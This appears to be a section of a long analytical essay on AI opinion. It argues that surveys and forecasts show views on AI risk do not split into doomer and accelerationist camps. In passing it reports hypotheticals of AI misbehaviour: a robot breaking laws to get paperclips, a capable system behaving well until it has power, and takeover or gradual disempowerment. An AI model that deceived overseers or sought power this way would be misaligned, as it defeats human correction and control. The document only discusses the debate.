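There is clearer evidence of camps on social media. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 Reddit communities: 15 that oppose AI, four that support it, two that host arguments between the sides, and four large forums for general discussion of AI. The researchers used an AI model to label each post as toxic or not, after testing it against human judgments of 766 posts. The model labelled 30.0% of posts toxic in the communities that take sides or host arguments, and 4.4% in the general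 forums. Two thirds of the toxic posts in the pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI, while the most common target in the anti-AI communities was people who support it.

The communities built around the conflict wrote 19% of the posts in the analysis and 62% of the toxic ones. Someone who mainly remembers the angry posts is therefore mostly remembering people who had already picked a side. These communities also grew from 124 posts a month in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, though the toxic share has been fairly stable since 2024.

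However, much of this conflict is about AI-generated art and the use of artists' work as training data, not extinction. Zhang and colleagues also chose most of the communities for having taken a side, so the study doesn't show how many Reddit users belong to a camp.

### Misjudging the other side

False polarisation is the belief that two groups disagree more than they do, and political scientists have measured it in American politics. Levendusky and Malhotra (2016), in *(Mis)perceptions of Partisan Polarization in the American Public*, asked a nationally representative sample for their own positions on policy issues and for the positions they thought typical Democratic and Republican voters held. Comparing the answers showed that people overestimated the gap between the parties and misjudged the opposing party more than their own.

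*The Parties in Our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2018) found that Americans greatly misjudge who belongs to each party. They thought that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2%, and that 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when it was 6%. People who were given the correct figures for the opposing party came to see its supporters as less extreme, which shows that the misperception was causing some of the apparent distance between the parties.

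An equivalent experiment on AI would ask people how many researchers are sure of doom or sure of success, show half of them the real distribution, and test whether that half then saw the two sides as closer. The correction might not work on experts, since the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk understood each other well and still disagreed. But those participants had spent far longer listening to the other side than most people do.

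### Misjudging colleagues

Two surveys have measured how well people who work on AI know the opinions of their own field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The respondents included 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who had done so. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges of 20 percentage points.

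| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
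| Researchers should use more insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Respondents expected opinion on the first statement to be evenly split, but only one in six agreed with it. They also expected an even split over working with other disciplines, which four in five supported. Only two of the survey's questions, both about whether AI needs built-in knowledge of language, were noticeably more controversial than respondents expected.

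Michael and colleagues suggest two explanations. Social media may amplify controversy, or people who are unsure may guess something near 50%. The table is consistent with the second explanation, since nearly all the predictions lie between 47% and 65%, whatever the true figure was. People had little idea how accurate their predictions were. The 5% who felt completely confident made the largest errors on average.

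Respondents predicted their colleagues' opinions on AGI fairly accurately. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI should be a priority for the field, and 57% agreed that recent progress was a significant step towards AGI. But a guess of 50% would also have been nearly right on these questions, so we can't tell whether respondents knew their colleagues' views or were guessing. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers exaggerate controversy in their field, but it provides no evidence that they do so about AGI.

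Nearly nine in ten respondents thought that NLP research would have a good effect on the world, over 15 points more than respondents had predicted, and Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be over-represented in public. But 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Most of them also expected the field to do good, and Grace and colleagues found similar worried optimists a year later. Michael and colleagues describe a camp of optimists about language models and a camp of pessimists, but conclude that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

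The second survey covered people whom outsiders would call doomers. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 people involved in effective altruism. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves and then for their community. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers mostly did not expect AGI within five years, but thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw alignment research as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most did not. And they were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be.

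The effective altruists made a similar mistake. They rated AI risk and existential risk 3.84 out of 5 as promising causes, and predicted that their community would rate them 4.43. About a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on causes concerned with the long-term future, but the group predicted that more than 40% would.

Both groups imagined that their own community was closer to the doomer stereotype than it was. Guessing near the middle can't explain these errors, because the effective altruists' predictions were further from the neutral score of 3 than the true average, and the alignment researchers' predictions about AGI were on the wrong side of neutral. Alignment researchers were accurate about which research directions their colleagues thought promising, perhaps because they read each other's papers and discuss research directions more often.

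AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on two online forums, so some of these errors may reflect differences between the respondents and the community as a whole. For example, if the researchers who expected AGI soonest were too busy to respond, their colleagues' predictions about the community could have been right. The stereotype was also partly true, since more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

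### Do the loud minorities matter more?

One objection is that the views of most researchers matter less than those of the few people who lead AI companies, fund research and advise governments. If those few are split into two camps, reporters are right to describe the camps, even if thousands of survey respondents belong to neither.

AE Studio found some support for this reply. The causes that received the most money within effective altruism matched members' guesses about their community's views more closely than its actual views. AE Studio's explanation is that large funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than the average member did, and that members mistook the funders' priorities for everyone's. If so, the respondents' mistaken guesses about their community reflected the opinions that had the most influence.

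Still, a leader's camp is an unreliable guide to their actions, since several leaders who signed the extinction statement kept building more powerful models. Leaders also need employees, allies and voters, and anyone who assumes those people fall into the two camps too will misjudge which proposals they would accept.

Prominent figures in the debate also seem to disagree less about what they want than their labels suggest. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to identify the points behind each disagreement. About two thirds of these points were forecasts or beliefs about cause and effect, and 11% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

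Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about what AI will do could harden into conflicts of identity and value. New evidence can change people's forecasts, but it rarely changes whom they see as enemies. Disagreements may already have hardened this way in the angriest Reddit communities, where people mostly insult each other rather than the technology.

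## Questions and positions that two camps leave out

When researchers write about AI in their own words, they mostly bring up topics other than catastrophe and speed, the subjects of the two labels. The best evidence is the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which let respondents write their own answers.

### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024 and emailed about 99,500 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. About 7,600 people started the questionnaire in June and July 2024, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6%. The team analysed responses from the 4,260 who finished it and consented, about 4% of those invited. Over three quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

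One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 written answers. The team tried software that sorts text into topics but found it unhelpful, so they read the answers and gave each one up to three of 51 codes.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by people who intend harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
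| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a correction to the public attention that extinction gets. Karanam, the main coder, draws the same lesson in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey suggests they are not. But the survey question asked only for each person's top worry, so it can't support that conclusion. Existential risk would score 0% if every researcher saw a 5% chance of extinction but worried more about jobs, and 100% if every researcher put the chance at one in a thousand but still worried about it most. The 3.4% is therefore compatible with the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found for the probability of extremely bad outcomes.

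People can take a danger seriously and still rank it below others that seem more likely or closer. Five of the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied argued that threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens were more credible than an AI takeover. This argument is about priorities, and someone who makes it may not be optimistic about AI.

Some respondents expressed related fears in other words, which the team coded separately as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%. An answer could carry several codes, so the share of people who expressed any of these worries lies between 4% and 12%. It is probably nearer 12%, because the codes for how people use AI rarely overlapped. Those four codes add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers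 had at least one of them, so few answers can have had two.

The boundaries between the codes are also unclear. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to engineer a pandemic would probably be coded under malicious use, though many people would call that a catastrophic risk. Karanam notes that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant. Even so, at least 88% of answers mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control.

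O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). The same belief went with both more enthusiasm and more fear, which should not happen if opinion runs along a single line from one to the other.

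The published comparisons don't show whether the same people both wanted speed and feared disaster, and Field's smaller survey suggests that they were often different people. The most likely explanation is that both camps draw on people who expect AGI. Among people who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. An argument between doomers and accelerationists mostly leaves out people who don't think AGI is inevitable.

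Several other questions had little to do with either danger or speed. Only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. A majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, and two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. We can't infer from someone being a doomer whether they think illustrators should have a say in how companies use their drawings.

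The argument over how fast to develop AI also leaves out what it should be developed to do. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that developers could aim AI at replacing workers or at making them more capable, and that too much research now goes into replacing them. Changing the industry's speed would not change that aim.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the best-known position that fits neither label. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They argue that AI's abilities could improve very quickly without the economy changing at the same speed, because each step between the laboratory and the economy takes time. Researchers invent a method,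 firms build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly designed AI would get the chance to do enormous damage. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. Doomers reply that a clever enough system would behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on using AI and access to the system's internals. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is about whether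 developers could handle deception this way in systems far more capable than the people inspecting them.

They worry more about what people and companies will do with AI, such as deepening inequality, carrying out mass surveillance and weakening the free press. They recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, through better defences, incident reporting and wide access to AI. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because one leak or failure could then undo the whole defence.

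If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is coming, it may be safer for a few closely watched companies to control it, but if AI is normal technology, concentrating control makes inequality and abuse of power worse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think compromise between these two worldviews is unlikely to work, although they list measures that would help either way, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

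They side with accelerationists against restrictions on releasing models, but the harms they consider likely are closer to those described by the industry's critics, so their position is not a midpoint between the camps. They also refuse to estimate p(doom), which they consider meaningless because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore can't be placed on a scale from low to high p(doom).

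Others accept only half of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, since employment has held up so far, but he thinks AI is becoming dangerous in areas such as hacking and biology, and that governments may have to keep some products off the market.

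Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt, so misuse could spread faster than economic change. But they argue that restricting the best models would gain at most a few months before freely downloadable ones caught up, and that governments should use any delay to strengthen defences.

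*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a rebuttal by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The group disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that humans can control AI safely without first giving it the right goals. The main disagreement is whether AI that improves itself could also remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

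In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near such self-improvement, and that the outside obstacles would remain in any case. Narayanan was more guarded in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", gave self-improving AI as his example, and said people should take that possibility seriously.

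### Harm without a takeover

Some people expect serious harm from AI because it is weak. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by prominent experts, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He dismisses the claim that AI companies are on a path to AGI, yet expects their existing products to destabilise society by producing persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale. Someone using only two labels could wrongly call him a doomer for the warning or an accelerationist for doubting that AI will become powerful.

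Unreliable AI does damage when people trust it too much. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the medical software company Epic, that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

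Worries of this kind are common among researchers. In the London survey, the codes for hype, poor performance, uncritical use and public misunderstanding of AI add up to 17.5% of answers, compared with 12% for the codes related to existential risk. Both totals count some answers twice, so the comparison is rough.

Another group fears that people will slowly lose control of the future. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions build up until society is too fragile to recover from a shock. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors describe a related process, "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people across the economy, culture and government until those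 systems no longer respond to human wishes.

Kasirzadeh shares the doomers' concern with existential risk, but someone watching only for a rogue machine could miss the danger she describes. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote her distinction, also prioritize slow, systemic harms. Unlike her, they think such harms are unlikely to be existential, and they blame the present course of capitalism more than cyberattackers and other hostile actors.

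A third worry is that AI will work exactly as its owners want. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the hypothesis that states rich in oil or minerals tend to become less democratic. A ruler who can live off oil has little need for an educated, productive population, and so has less reason to provide schools or freedoms. If companies and governments could produce wealth by renting AI workers, Drago and Laine argue, citizens everywhere would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Making AI obedient, which is the goal of much safety research, would not prevent this and could make it easier.

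Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their distrust of central control, but he considers superintelligent AI an exceptional danger. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and to proceed more carefully with others. A survey question about his preferred rate of AI progress would not, alone, capture this proposal.

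### Building fast out of fear

People who fear AI and build it as quickly as they can are the hardest to place in the two-camp picture. In 2023 a commenter on *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* objected that its three groups left out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The commenter suggested that Altman and Yudkowsky largely agreed about how dangerous AI is but disagreed about how hard it would be to make it safe.

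Amodei's reason for building is partly geopolitical. He has argued that AI companies in democracies need better models than China's to prevail, and that an early lead might become permanent. Many of Anthropic's defenders also make a safety argument, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. They see the company as a "cautious actor" that can do safety research on the most advanced systems, set standards that its rivals feel pressure to match, and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

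The argument works if rivals would build equally dangerous systems almost as soon anyway, since a cautious company would then gain little by staying out, but not if each new entrant makes everyone else hurry. The history Justen tells gives some support to the critics, because fear of what someone else would build helped to create two of the leading laboratories, and each added another competitor. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon gave them their first major funding. Altman and Musk later started OpenAI to stop Hassabis, one of those founders, from creating an "AGI dictatorship". Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough.

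| Position | Named holder | Expected speed | Expected harm | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades for most social and economic effects | Inequality, misuse, concentrated power | Resilience and wide access |
| Harm from weak or overhyped AI | Marcus | AGI is not close on the current path | Mass-produced falsehoods, misplaced trust | Independent oversight of AI companies |
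| Gradual loss of control | Kasirzadeh | Harms build up over time | Society becomes too fragile to recover | Monitoring and reducing harms that feed on each other |
| Concentrated power | Drago and Laine | Fast enough to replace most workers | Citizens lose their bargaining power | Spreading AI widely, stronger democratic institutions |
| Defensive acceleration | Buterin | Possibly very fast | Attack becomes easier than defence | Speeding up protective technologies |
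| Building before others do | Amodei | Powerful AI within a few years | Misaligned AI, misuse, victory for autocracies | Staying at the frontier while doing safety research |

People who agree in one column of the table can disagree in another. Amodei and Yudkowsky both expect extremely powerful AI, but Amodei runs a company that builds it and Yudkowsky wants to shut such companies down. Drago and Laine share Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of concentrated power, but expect AI to do far more of the world's work. Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin all favour stronger defences, though Buterin takes superintelligence much more seriously. The people named are prominent advocates, and there is no good count of how many people agree with each.

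### AI ethics against AI safety

Before the public heard of doomers and accelerationists, people who work on the dangers of AI already pictured their own field as two camps, "ethics" and "alignment". Thorburn and colleagues (2023) describe the stereotypes in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*. Ethics people supposedly care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, think these problems are social, and consider AI overhyped. Alignment people supposedly care about extinction, think the problem is technical, and believe the hype. This picture became prominent after the pause letter of March 2023, when several ethics researchers complained that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing.

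The usual names for the two sides favour one or the other. Using "safety" to mean preventing extinction suggests that a biased system is safe for the people it discriminates against. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon be over, and makes those who study it sound short-sighted.

Thorburn and colleagues think the main underlying disagreement is whether people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that no one can control. Alignment researchers generally expect so, while ethics researchers consider it very unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. That disagreement leads to others about urgency, which rules are proportionate, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The two sides also dispute whether they compete for money. Yet both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both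 worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability.

Many people don't match either stereotype. Thorburn and colleagues list seven questions that divide experts, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be measured, and whether companies benefit from talk of extinction. Even with only yes or no answers, the questions allow 128 combinations, and the two stereotypes cover two of them. Some combinations are unlikely because the answers are related, but Thorburn and colleagues name people who agree with parts of each side.

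Its evidence is mostly news articles, blogs and social media posts, with some references withheld because the subject is sensitive. This shows that the grievances exist, but not how many researchers share them. The claim that most people would welcome attempts to bridge the divide rests on the writers' impression.

In their 2024 conference abstract *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas extend the lesson to the conflict between accelerationists and people who favour caution. They warn that sorting opinion into exclusive groups leaves fewer "surprising validators", people willing to say when the other side is right. Without them, members of each group may assume they are alone in their doubts.

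The split between ethics and safety researchers is only partly comparable to the one between doomers and accelerationists. Ethics and safety researchers disagree mainly about priorities. A government can fund work on both bias and extinction risk, and an organisation can often satisfy both groups by giving the problems to different teams, as Bristow and colleagues recommend. Doomers and accelerationists can make incompatible demands, because a government can't both halt the training of larger models and let it continue.

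### Whether three camps lose less

The most common way to fix the two-camp picture is to add a third camp. At least four published maps include one, but the third camp is not the same in all of them.

| Map | Camps | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* | Doomers, boosters, realists | Which dangers matter, and whether AGI is near |
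| Schneier on Security | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Whether the main threat is extinction, injustice or foreign rivals |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Existential-risk proponents, accelerationists, critical AI scholars | How each group assesses AI's risks |
| Amadori and colleagues | Dominance, extinction, replacement | How powerful AI will become, and whether people can control it |

A third label can mark the middle of a single scale, as AFP's "cautious middle" does. If opinions follow a bell curve and we divide people into three equal groups, from least to most worried, the labels keep about 79% of the variation that the full scale would explain, compared with 64% for two equal groups. This is an improvement, but the labels still reflect people's answers to only one question.

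The third camp in these maps consists of realists, reformers and critical scholars, who worry about something other than extinction. Including them adds a second question to the map, rather than a middle position on the first. The London survey suggests that this is the more useful way to fix the two-camp picture, because most researchers worry mainly about present or near-term harms, which neither doomers nor accelerationists emphasise.

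The drawback is a third camp so large that membership reveals little about a person's views. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* counts both Timnit Gebru, who fears the power of large technology companies, and the national security analyst Klon Kitchen, who fears China, as realists. The factions described in Schneier on Security would separate them, because national security has its own "warrior" faction. But that faction combines people sincerely concerned about terrorists or China with people who want defence contracts, and Andreessen's belief that technology solves every material problem has no clear place in it.

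Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps: a problem statement by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. MIRI expects extinction unless governments intervene, while Andreessen expects abundance if they do not intervene. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology. Ranking the texts from pessimistic to optimistic would leave out this position, because it is neither a forecast nor a preference about how fast AI should develop.

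Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future of AI as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies people consider. But they also report that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject, which fits that conclusion poorly. They rely on manifestos, which organisations write to set themselves apart, so the camps look more distinct than they are. They acknowledge that three groups do not cover the full range of views.

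The map by Amadori and colleagues is the most useful for following arguments, because it shows which beliefs lead to which conclusions. People who hold the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines both expect superintelligence, probably soon, but disagree about whether its makers could control it. Who builds it first matters enormously if they could, because that country might overpower all the others, but hardly matters if they couldn't. People who hold the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the basic structure of economies and states.

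The map works less well for sorting people. The replacement doctrine covers both LeCun, who expects AI to make people smarter, and Marcus, who thinks it threatens democracy. Amodei appears under all three doctrines because he thinks a lead in AI could become permanent, sees a sizeable chance of catastrophe, and wrote an essay about curing diseases and ending poverty. Amadori and colleagues admit that the doctrines have porous boundaries and that many experts hedge between them. It makes more sense to say that Amodei gives some weight to three possible futures than to assign him to one.

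Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use two scales instead of a list of camps. One measures how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles that slow such change. They say that many AI company leaders score high on the first and low on the second. Their own theses put them high on both, a position that is lost when people are sorted into believers and sceptics. Scales allow for differences of degree, but neither of these covers extinction, so they could not distinguish Andreessen from Yudkowsky.

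Maps also tend to record organisations better than opinions. Justen counts people as a "tribe" only if they share a sense of comradeship and some infrastructure, such as conferences, forums or funders. This excludes academic researchers and the normal-technology view, although Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who run AI strategy in various industries already thought much as they do. Justen left the normal-technology view out because nobody was spending millions to promote it or build a community around it. That may be starting to change, because in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit research organisation to pursue their approach.

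## How the two-camp picture distorts forecasts

A person's p(doom) usually combines two judgments: how fast AI will improve, and how dangerous it would be at each speed. Sorting people into camps by that number doesn't show which judgment they disagree about. People who think in terms of two camps may also be tempted to choose a forecast midway between them, or to trust a forecast because they trust the camp it came from.

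### Merging speed with danger

In LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe this large could happen.

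Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the panel's figures of a 10% risk if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Ana gives rapid progress a 25% chance and Ben gives it 75%. If we ignore the scenarios in between, Ana's total risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, and Ben's is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. Ben looks more like a doomer because his total is twice Ana's, but they agree about how dangerous AI would be at either speed.

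Carla's total is also 8%, but she agrees with Ana about speed. Her total is higher than Ana's because she thinks rapid progress would bring a 26% chance of catastrophe.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Ben | 75% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Carla | 25% | 26% | 2% | 8% |

Someone who called everyone above 5% a doomer would put Ben and Carla in one camp and Ana in the other. But once the speed of progress is clear, Ana and Ben will agree, whether it was slow or rapid. Carla will agree with them only if it was slow, because if it was rapid she will say 26% while they say 10%. News about AI's abilities could therefore end the disagreement between Ana and Ben and start one between Carla and the other two.

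The panel's conditional forecasts reflect both the speed of AI progress and whatever tends to accompany rapid progress, such as a race between countries. A slowdown wouldn't necessarily remove those other conditions, so the figures don't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

Ana, Ben and Carla are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and there is no good measurement of how often readers mistake a disagreement about speed for one about danger. But real people do disagree in these ways. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually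 all tasks before 2028, and called for the industry to pause or substantially slow its work on the most advanced models.

In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues that people need more time to make superintelligence safe. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Like Ana and Ben, he and the AI Futures Project disagree more about how fast AI will advance than about how dangerous it is.

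People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about its risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the concerned and sceptical groups both expected very capable AI this century, but remained far apart on the risk of catastrophe.

Even "speed" can mean several things. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has a given ability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Someone who thinks tests measure AI progress poorly can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for powerful AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that powerful AI is decades away.

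### Speed raises the benefits too

LEAP's tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected much better health if AI progress is rapid. The table combines forecasts from this wave with some from the ninth.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
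|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The experts expected smaller gains in developing countries and almost no change in how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

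On these figures, Ben should expect both a higher risk of catastrophe and longer lives than Ana, because he thinks rapid progress is more likely. A single scale from fear to enthusiasm can't show this, since the higher risk would put him closer to fear than Ana and the longer lives would put him closer to enthusiasm.

Andreessen argues that slowing AI down causes deaths, and the forecasts allow a rough comparison between the lives rapid progress would save and those it would put at risk. Adding eight percentage points to the chance of losing at least a tenth of about eight billion people means at least 64 million more expected deaths. At the rate forecast for 2050, rapid progress would prevent 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases, so it would take about 56 years to save as many people. This comparison leaves out the other benefits of rapid progress, such as ten more years of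 life for Americans, and the generations who would never be born if the catastrophe were extinction. People who accept every number in the table could still disagree about whether rapid progress is worth the risk, because they value these benefits and losses differently.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 30%. Someone who pictures two camps might try to be fair to both by averaging the estimates, which gives about 15%.

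Another common way to combine probabilities is the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 0.1% is 1 to 999 and 30% is 3 to 7. The square root of 1/999 times 3/7 is about 0.021, which converts back to a probability of about 2%. Nobody on the panel believes this figure or the 15%, which is more than seven times as large.

The median is no better than the mean in this case. When half the panel answers 0.1% and half answers 30%, any number from 0.1% to 30% divides the panel evenly, and the usual convention of taking the midpoint gives about 15% again. If one more person joins, the median becomes 0.1% or 30%, depending on which half that person agrees with.

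The average also depends mostly on the worried half's forecasts, while the geometric mean of odds depends mostly on the sceptics'. If the sceptics had said 0.001%, the average would still be 15%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.2%. If the worried half had said 60%, the average would double to 30%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise to about 4%. People could therefore choose the formula that suits their conclusion without changing any forecasts.

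How a panel's opinions are combined could affect a real decision. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the risk is above 5%, someone using the average would buy it, while someone using the geometric mean of odds would not, even though both started from the same opinions.

Combining forecasts is still often useful. Someone who has to act today, and who thinks each half of the panel is equally likely to be right, should use the average. Pooling also tends to improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the short-term questions in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Those questions had answers by 2025, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction in the same way, so the result is weaker evidence about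 them.

A pooled figure misleads when people treat it as a description of what experts think. The panel in the example is an extreme case, but the groups in the institute's eight-week debate were also very far apart. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their forecasts separately, at 20% and 0.12%. Averaging the two would have given 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds would have given 1.7%.

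The choice of formula also matters in ordinary surveys, but less. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9% and a median of 5%, so a journalist could nearly double the reported figure by choosing the average. Different summaries of the same survey can therefore look like disagreement between experts. No one knows how often this misleads readers.

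A pooled figure can also make a panel seem unanimous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with the 2% chance that "experts" gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. But 2% is a median, so half of those experts gave 2% or more, and Amodei is an expert too. The estimates are also for different outcomes, since a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction.

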